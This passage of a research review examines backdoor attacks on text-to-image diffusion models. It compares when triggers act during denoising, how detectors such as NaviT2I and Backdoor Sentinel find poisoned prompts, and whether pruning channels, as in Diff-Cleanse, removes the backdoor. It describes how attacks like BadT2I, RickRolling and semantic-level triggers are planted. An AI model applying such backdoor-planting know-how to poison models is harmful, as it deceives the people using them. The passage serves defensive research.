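NaviT2I shows that activations are unusually sensitive to the trigger word, but not that a fixed set of neurons stays quiet on clean prompts and responds to the trigger. Like TAC in its 2022 form, δ ignores a neuron's starting level and the direction of the change. δ also averages over the whole layer, so ten outputs that each change by 1 count as much as 1,000 outputs that each change by 0.01. The neurons that change could be different for every prompt.

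NaviT2I detects the RickRolling attack almost perfectly from activations in the U-Net, even though the attack leaves the U-Net's weights unchanged. A strong early signal can therefore appear in layers that have no backdoored neurons.

The coverage study also lacks a control with the same triggers in a clean model, since all four of its models were backdoored.

### Why two experiments found different timing

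Lin and colleagues and Zhai's team both recorded activations in Stable Diffusion, but they measured different things.

| | BackdoorDM | Neuron coverage study | NaviT2I |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs compared | Clean and poisoned prompts | A prompt with and without one word | A prompt with and without one word |
| Layers | First two feed-forward layers | Whole model | Linear and convolutional layers of the U-Net |
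| Measure | Change in each neuron's L2 norm | Change in the share of outputs above a threshold | Average absolute change, added over layers |
| Denoising steps | All 50 | All | First only |

The choice of layers could explain the difference. The trigger can barely affect the first two feed-forward layers at the first step, but Zhai's team also measured deeper layers, which receive much more information from the prompt.

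The measures could also be responsible. A difference of norms misses a trigger that redistributes activity without changing the norm. NaviT2I's formula detects such a change in a linear layer but can miss it in a convolutional layer, where it first averages over positions.

In late steps, coverage has the opposite weakness. The clean and poisoned runs produce different pictures, which may activate different neurons but about the same number of them. Coverage would then hardly change, even though the norms of individual neurons changed a lot.

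The theorem compares two prompts on the same partly denoised image. In separate runs the images diverge, and the theorem doesn't limit the differences that result. Late differences that come only from the images would therefore also be consistent with the theorem.

None of these explanations has been tested by applying both measures to the same layers, attacks and steps. To separate drift from the trigger's direct effect, an experimenter could give the network the current image twice at each step of a clean run, once with the clean prompt and once with the poisoned one. Any late differences that remained would show that the feed-forward neurons were still responding to the prompt itself, while those that disappeared would have come from drift.

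### Detectors that follow the whole generation process

Other detectors measure attention, noise predictions or the evolving image instead of individual neurons. *Dynamic Attention Analysis for Backdoor Detection in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tracks cross-attention maps, which show how strongly each part of the image draws on each part of the prompt. In poisoned prompts, attention to the marker that ends the prompt changed unusually slowly compared with attention to the words. The signal was clearest in early steps, but the paper only tested windows of up to about ten steps that began within the first four. Prompts poisoned by BadT2I and EvilEdit were again the hardest to tell from clean ones. The better version of the method reached AUROCs of 61.3% and 80.2% on these two attacks, and above 97% on the other three.

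*Backdoor Sentinel* compares the network's noise predictions at neighbouring steps:

D_t = mean squared difference between ε̂_t and ε̂_{t−1}

This value follows a stable course on clean prompts but jumps at certain steps, usually early ones, on poisoned prompts. The detector learns the normal range at each step from 500 clean prompts and flags any prompt whose value falls outside it. It checks only the first 30 of 50 steps, so its detection scores don't cover the last 20.

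One personalised backdoor, by contrast, barely disturbed the noise predictions at first, and its clearest anomalies came in the middle or later steps. NaviT2I, which uses only the first step, reached an AUROC of 65.8% on it, compared with 81.3% for the new detector. The NaviT2I paper reported almost perfect detection of a personalised backdoor, but that one had a different trigger and target.

Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) found a different best time in *Learning Normal Diffusion Dynamics for Backdoor Defense in Text-to-Image Models*. They summarise each step by features such as the size and rate of change of the cross-attention, the partly denoised image and the predicted noise. They train a separate network on clean prompts to predict the next step's features, and flag a prompt as suspicious if these predictions are far off over a window of five steps.

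They compared the stages of generation on BadT2I. Detection worked best in steps 16 to 30, less well in steps 31 to 50 and worst in steps 1 to 15. They suggest that the trigger's effects have not fully appeared in the early steps, and that large normal changes may hide them in the late ones.

Their results cast doubt on the first explanation. In their tests, NaviT2I reached an AUROC of 96.9% on BadT2I using only the first step. The trigger's effect was therefore already present in the network, even though their own features captured it poorly.

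The contrast between "early" and "middle" also comes partly from how the studies label the steps. *Backdoor Sentinel* chooses which steps to repair based on the anomalies it detects. It repairs the first 10 of 50 steps for BadT2I, but the first 30 for EvilEdit and the personalised backdoor, which include the other study's whole middle stage.

Results for the same detector also vary between papers. NaviT2I's AUROC on EvilEdit was 85.5% in its own paper, 74.8% in *Backdoor Sentinel* and 95.5% in tests by Li and colleagues. Li and colleagues also found RickRolling harder to detect than EvilEdit or BadT2I, whereas Zhai's team found it easier. The tests used different prompts and sometimes different triggers. The early signal may also depend on the architecture. On Stable Diffusion 3 Medium, which uses a transformer instead of a U-Net, NaviT2I did no better than chance at detecting BadT2I.

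### When a trigger acts and when it is easiest to detect

A detector has to distinguish the trigger's effect from normal variation between prompts, so a trigger is easiest to detect when its effect is largest relative to that variation. This may not be when the effect matters most for the picture. With the made-up numbers below, the stages rank in the same order as in the stage comparison on BadT2I.

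| Stage | Change caused by the trigger | Standard deviation on clean prompts | Change in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Middle | 2 | 0.5 | 4 |
| Late | 4 | 2 | 2 |

NaviT2I avoids much of this problem by comparing each prompt with a copy of itself that starts from the same noise. This cancels out most of the variation between prompts, so a change can stand out at the first step. A detector that compares a prompt with typical clean ones does not remove this variation.

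An early effect can also grow after the trigger has stopped acting. Li and colleagues describe the gap e_t between a poisoned and a clean run by

‖e_{t+1}‖ ≤ L_t · ‖e_t‖ + ‖δ_t‖

where t counts the steps in order, δ_t is the new disturbance from the trigger at step t, and L_t limits how much the step can magnify an existing gap. Suppose the trigger creates a gap of 1 at the first step and then does nothing, while every later step magnifies the gap by 10%. After 20 steps, the gap is 1.1¹⁹, or about 6.1. Someone who measured only the gap might conclude that the trigger acts late.

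Finding out when a trigger acts requires changing what happens at particular steps and checking the final picture. *Backdoor Sentinel* reports such a test for BadT2I. The attack never worked when training planted the backdoor only at the noise levels used in the last 40% of generation, but it worked every time when training used only the levels from the first 60%. According to the paper, late steps adjust only fine detail, so they can no longer change what the picture shows.

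Like the prompt-switching examples, this suggests that late steps are not enough, but the first 60% includes both the early and the middle steps. Training on steps 1 to 15 and steps 16 to 30 separately would show which the backdoor needs. The test also covers only BadT2I. For the personalised backdoor with late anomalies, switching prompts partway would show whether the trigger acts later or acts early with an effect that only becomes visible later.

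## Whether pruning neurons removes a diffusion backdoor

A trigger can raise a neuron's activation norm even if the neuron doesn't help produce the attacker's image, so the BackdoorDM plots can't show whether the backdoor depends on the neurons that stand out. Switching those neurons off and generating new images from poisoned inputs would test this. None of the four defences in the benchmark by Lin and colleagues does this. Two check for poisoned inputs, and the other two are meant to break the link between trigger and target without pruning neurons.

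Pruning succeeds if poisoned inputs no longer produce the target and clean inputs still produce good images. The second condition matters because a model that outputs only noise doesn't produce the target either.

### Target error and FID

If the target is a fixed picture, researchers usually measure the mean squared error (MSE) between the generated picture ŷ and the target y:

MSE = (1/n) · Σ (ŷᵢ − yᵢ)²

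where the sum runs over all n colour values. Chou's team backdoored a CIFAR-10 model with a grey square as the trigger and a picture of a hat as the target. Averaged over 10,000 poisoned inputs, the error was 0.000012, compared with 0.241 for the model before the attack.

The average error can hide an attack that still works part of the time. If pruning left half of the poisoned outputs as perfect hats and turned the rest into ordinary pictures, the average error would be about 0.12, which looks like a great improvement. Some studies therefore count the share of outputs whose error is below a threshold, such as 0.001, but this can miss successful attacks. With colour values from 0 to 1, a hat that is too bright by 0.04 everywhere has an error of 0.0016 and counts as a failed attack, although anyone would recognise it.

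For clean inputs, the usual measure is the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares generated pictures with real ones as groups. An image classifier called Inception turns every picture into a list of features, and FID compares the means μ and covariances Σ of the two groups:

FID = ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + Tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^½)

With a single feature, FID is the squared difference between the means plus the squared difference between the standard deviations, and lower is better. The hat model had an FID of 8.89, better than the 14.83 of the clean model it came from, so a good FID doesn't show whether a model has a backdoor. The useful figure is how much FID rises after pruning.

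### Pruning with a reconstructed trigger

*Diff-Cleanse* (Jiang, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) reports the most extensive pruning experiments, which tested its defence on 196 backdoored and 177 clean models, all unconditional. The attacks were BadDiffusion, VillanDiffusion and TrojDiff. TrojDiff's target can be a single picture or a whole class of pictures, such as horses.

The defender doesn't know the trigger, so the method first looks for a pattern that makes the generated pictures resemble one another:

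1. Add a random pattern to a batch of noise inputs and generate a picture from each.
2. Measure how similar the pictures are, using an image encoder.
3. Adjust the pattern to make them more similar, and repeat up to 100 times.

Some patterns make even a clean model produce only black pictures or noise, so the search penalises pictures whose entropy, a measure of how varied their colour values are, is extremely low or high. Without this penalty, the method distinguished backdoored models from clean ones with 51% to 75% accuracy, depending on the attack, compared with 97% to 100% with it. The reconstructed triggers looked different from the real ones but produced the attacker's target 71% to 100% of the time on average, depending on the type of model and attack.

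The method then scores every channel by its importance for the noise prediction:

I = Σₖ |θₖ · Σₜ ∂Lₜ/∂θₖ|

Here θₖ are the channel's weights and Lₜ is the prediction error at noise level t. Each term estimates how much the error would change if one weight were set to zero. Jiang and colleagues used only noise levels above 950 out of 1,000, which correspond to the first 5% of generation. They computed the score with and without the reconstructed trigger and pruned the channels in each layer whose scores differed most.

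A channel that scores 5 with the trigger and 1 without it would be pruned before one that scores 9 and 8. If later layers don't use a channel's output, its gradients and score are zero, however strongly it responds to the trigger. The score therefore comes closer to measuring dependence than an activation norm does, but it doesn't show whether the channel is dormant on clean inputs.

Pruning 1% to 2% of the channels in each layer and then fine-tuning removed the backdoors. The table compares some of the results with those of Diff-Pruning, a compression method that removes the channels least important for clean images.

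| Attack and training data | Rise in FID, Diff-Cleanse | Rise in FID, Diff-Pruning | Change in attack success, both methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadDiffusion, CIFAR-10 | 3.50 | 8.37 | −100 points |
| BadDiffusion, CelebA-HQ faces | 3.14 | 8.03 | −100 points |
| VillanDiffusion, CIFAR-10 | 2.76 | 4.38 | −96 points |
| VillanDiffusion, CelebA-HQ faces | 3.99 | 6.82 | −93 points |
| TrojDiff, CIFAR-10 | 4.05 | 6.44 | −100 points |
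| TrojDiff, CelebA faces | 3.16 | 5.51 | −89 points |

Jiang and colleagues say both methods can remove the backdoor fully, so a drop of 89 points presumably means that the attack originally worked only about 89% of the time.

Diff-Pruning had to prune 5% to 13% of the channels to remove the backdoor. Pruning 2% left both the backdoor and the clean images largely intact, so the choice of channels matters at that level. This result also counts against a simple version of the dormancy claim, in which the backdoor sits in the channels that clean images need least.

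### What pruning did and what fine-tuning did

Jiang and colleagues fine-tuned each pruned model for 40 passes over 3,000 to 6,000 pictures that the backdoored model had generated from clean noise. They trained it to predict the noise in these pictures and to match the unpruned model's predictions on them. They don't give separate figures for the pruned models before fine-tuning, or for fine-tuning without pruning, so we can't credit the results in the table to pruning alone.

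Pruning seems to have been necessary. An unpruned model already matches its own predictions perfectly and has little to learn from pictures it generated itself, so fine-tuning alone should barely change it. When Jiang and colleagues dropped the matching term, FID rose more (by 5.81 instead of 3.96 for BadDiffusion on CIFAR-10), but attack success fell by the same 100 points. The matching term thus helped preserve image quality but made no difference to the backdoor. However, pruning may have only weakened the backdoor, and fine-tuning may have erased the rest as the weights adjusted to the missing channels.

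In classifiers, fine-tuning can restore a partly pruned backdoor, as it did with the BadNets backdoor that Iwahana and colleagues had pruned. The Diff-Cleanse results show no similar recovery.

Jiang and colleagues also found that pruning worked even when the reconstructed trigger was poor at producing the target. They take this as a sign that the method is robust. It could also mean that the exact choice of channels matters less than they assume, since a poor trigger should give a less accurate ranking of channels.

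They also trained backdoored models with an extra penalty on the difference between clean and poisoned activations:

L′ = L + λ · ‖Δaₜ‖²

At λ = 0.1, image quality kept getting worse during training. At 0.001 and 0.01, the backdoor could be planted, but Diff-Cleanse still removed it, raising FID by 3.78 and 2.95, respectively. Pruning can therefore still remove a backdoor designed to be less visible in the activations. Jiang and colleagues don't report how far the penalty reduced the difference, so it is unclear how much less visible the backdoor became.

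### Setting channels to zero

In the same paper, Jiang and colleagues got a very different result when they took a CIFAR-10 model backdoored with BadDiffusion and set its trigger-sensitive channels to zero instead of removing them. The backdoor changed but didn't disappear, and the model began to produce the target image even from clean noise. They also report that backdoors pruned this way tend to return after fine-tuning.

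In a plain ReLU network, setting a channel's output to zero has the same effect as removing the channel. This isn't true of the U-Net that Ho and colleagues used, because it contains group normalisation, which rescales several channels by their shared mean and standard deviation. Suppose a group has three channels with the values 0, 4 and 8, where the 0 comes from a pruned channel. The mean is 4 and the standard deviation is about 3.3, so normalisation changes the pruned channel's value to about −1.2, which passes to the next layer. If the channel is removed instead, the other two become −1 and 1. Fine-tuning can also make zeroed weights nonzero again unless the program holds them at zero.

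These differences may explain the result, but the paper doesn't test them. It also shows only one visual example and doesn't report how many channels were zeroed. The experiment is still relevant because zeroing trigger-sensitive channels is close to what someone would try after seeing the BackdoorDM plots.

### Adversarial Neuron Pruning on diffusion models

Chou's team tried Adversarial Neuron Pruning on BadDiffusion without pruning any neurons. They used only the method's first half, which changes the weights to cause errors on clean inputs. Backdoored classifiers tend to output the attacker's label when their weights change in this way, so the team hoped to reveal the backdoor by getting a backdoored diffusion model to output the target picture without the trigger.

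They had to alter the method. Limiting the changes relative to the size of the weights made the gradients explode, so they limited the multipliers themselves:

a = φ(δwx + ξb)

They also replaced the original optimiser. They tested models trained on data that was 5%, 20% or 50% poisoned, with three learning rates and three limits on δ and ξ. For each setting, they generated 2,048 images and measured the error relative to the true target, so a low error meant that the backdoor had been exposed. The table shows how the error changed at a 5% poisoning rate.

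| Learning rate | Pass 1 | Pass 2 | Pass 3 | Pass 4 | Pass 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00005 | 0.050 | 0.038 | 0.048 | 0.046 | 0.042 |
| 0.0001 | 0.062 | 0.057 | 0.030 | 0.047 | 0.106 |
| 0.0002 | 0.114 | 0.135 | 0.151 | 0.158 | 0.163 |

At a learning rate of 0.0001, the output came closer to the target for three passes and then turned black, with an error of 0.106. The models with more poisoned examples ended with exactly the same error at both higher learning rates, so their outputs had probably turned black too. The lowest error in any setting was 0.013, but a defender couldn't have identified that setting, because computing the error requires the target.

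Chou's team conclude that the method is unstable and very sensitive to the learning rate, but they don't explain why. One possible reason is that a damaged classifier with ten labels must still output one of them, and the backdoor makes the attacker's label a likely one, but a damaged diffusion model can output any picture, including a black one.

*Watch the Watcher! Backdoor Attacks on Security-Enhancing Diffusion Models* (2024) applies the same method to DIFF2, an attack on diffusion models that clean up images before a classifier labels them. Even with the full clean data set, the defence worked only by severely reducing accuracy on clean images. At a learning rate of 0.00005, clean accuracy had fallen below 25% by the time attack success fell below 20%. At 0.0002, attack success was almost zero and clean accuracy was about 10%, no better than guessing among ten classes.

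The paper's explanation is that the backdoor and ordinary denoising are so entangled that pruning one harms the other. But Chou's team had already used both learning rates and found 0.0002 too high in their test. Some of the damage may therefore come from an unstable search rather than from shared neurons.

### Later attacks

*Backdoor Attacks on Discrete Graph Diffusion Models* (2025) reports a fine-pruning test of a new attack on a model that generates small molecules. Neurons were ranked using five batches of clean data, and the model was fine-tuned for five passes. The attack still succeeded 95% of the time with 10% of the neurons pruned, and 67% of the time with 20% pruned. At 20%, 97% of the molecules generated from clean inputs were still chemically valid.

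This backdoor evidently didn't depend only on the least active tenth of the neurons. The drop at 20% is more ambiguous because clean output worsened only slightly, as one would expect if some of the newly pruned neurons served mostly the backdoor. The paper concludes that suppressing the attack requires removing a large part of the model's capacity.

Some newer backdoors may have no separate neurons to prune. In *Semantic-level Backdoor Attack against Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026) planted a backdoor triggered by a meaning instead of a fixed word. It activates when a prompt describes a particular combination of subject, action, object and scene, in any wording. The attack succeeded every time on the data sets they tested.

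Chen and colleagues inserted this backdoor by changing only the matrices that turn the prompt into keys and values in the cross-attention layers, so restoring those matrices from a clean copy would remove it. But a backdoor confined to certain layers can still be spread over every neuron in them. Each part of the trigger also occurs in ordinary prompts, so there is little reason to expect any neuron to stay silent until the whole combination appears.

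### Pruning ordinary concepts

Better evidence that a small part of a diffusion model can control what it draws comes from models without backdoors. In ConceptPrune, Chavhan and colleagues compared prompts such as "a cat in Van Gogh style" with "a cat" in Stable Diffusion v1.5. For a weight W₂[i, j], which carries hidden neuron j to output i of a feed-forward layer, the importance score is

S[i, j] = |W₂[i, j]| · ‖hⱼ‖₂

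They set a weight to zero if its score on the Van Gogh prompts was among the highest few per cent for its output and was higher than its score on the plain prompts. For most concepts, they only needed to combine the weights found in the first 10 of 50 denoising steps. They did not retrain the model.

The pruned weights made up about 0.12% of the model. Pruning reduced the number of prompts that produced nudity from 796 to 47, out of 4,703 chosen to provoke inappropriate images. When each of ten object classes was removed in turn, a classifier recognised the removed object in an average of 1.8% of the pictures meant to show it, and the other objects in 80.4% of theirs. Removing an artist's style raised FID from 14.5 to 16.9 on average.

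Chavhan and colleagues call these weights "skilled neurons", but each is a single connection. A layer near the input has 1,280 hidden neurons and 320 outputs. Pruning 1% of the connections to each output removes about 13 per output, or 4,160 in all. These connections could all come from the same 13 neurons or from all 1,280. We therefore can't tell from the 0.12% figure how many neurons are involved, only that few weights are enough.

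Removing a backdoor also differs from removing a concept. A defender can erase Van Gogh's style by destroying the model's ability to draw it. But if a trigger turns dogs into cats, destroying the model's ability to draw cats would stop the attack and also ruin ordinary requests for cats. The defender has to break the link between the trigger and the cat while preserving the model's ability to draw both animals. Even ordinary concepts weren't cleanly separate, since removing the English springer, a breed of dog, also removed some related breeds.

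Finding the weights to prune also requires prompts that contain the concept. Anyone can write these for Van Gogh, but for a backdoor, the defender would first have to find the trigger. If the attack changes only the text encoder, as RickRolling does, the link between the trigger and the target isn't in the U-Net, so pruning the U-Net could stop the attack only by damaging its ability to draw the target.

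### No comparison with random pruning

No published study appears to compare pruning the neurons in a diffusion model that have the largest difference between clean and poisoned activations with pruning the same number at random. Jiang and colleagues come closest, but they ranked channels by a gradient score for their main results. Diff-Pruning is also a poor substitute for random pruning because it is designed to pick the channels that matter least.

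A random comparison is especially important here because changes that don't target particular neurons can also stop a diffusion backdoor. Chou's team found that clipping the model's estimate of the final image to the normal range of colour values at every denoising step was enough. In the hat model, this raised the target error from 0.000012 to 0.109 without changing any weights, while FID went from 8.89 to 8.90. Switching to a faster sampling method raised the error from 0.009 to 0.128 in a model trained with 10% poisoned examples and a stop sign as both trigger and target.

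If a backdoor is that fragile, removing any 2% of the channels might stop it. The test would have to compare pruning the most responsive neurons with pruning random ones, remove the same number from each layer in both cases, and measure the target error and FID before any fine-tuning. If random pruning left the target intact and pruning the most responsive neurons removed it at a similar FID, the backdoor would depend on those neurons. If both removed it, the activation differences would not have helped the defender choose where to prune.
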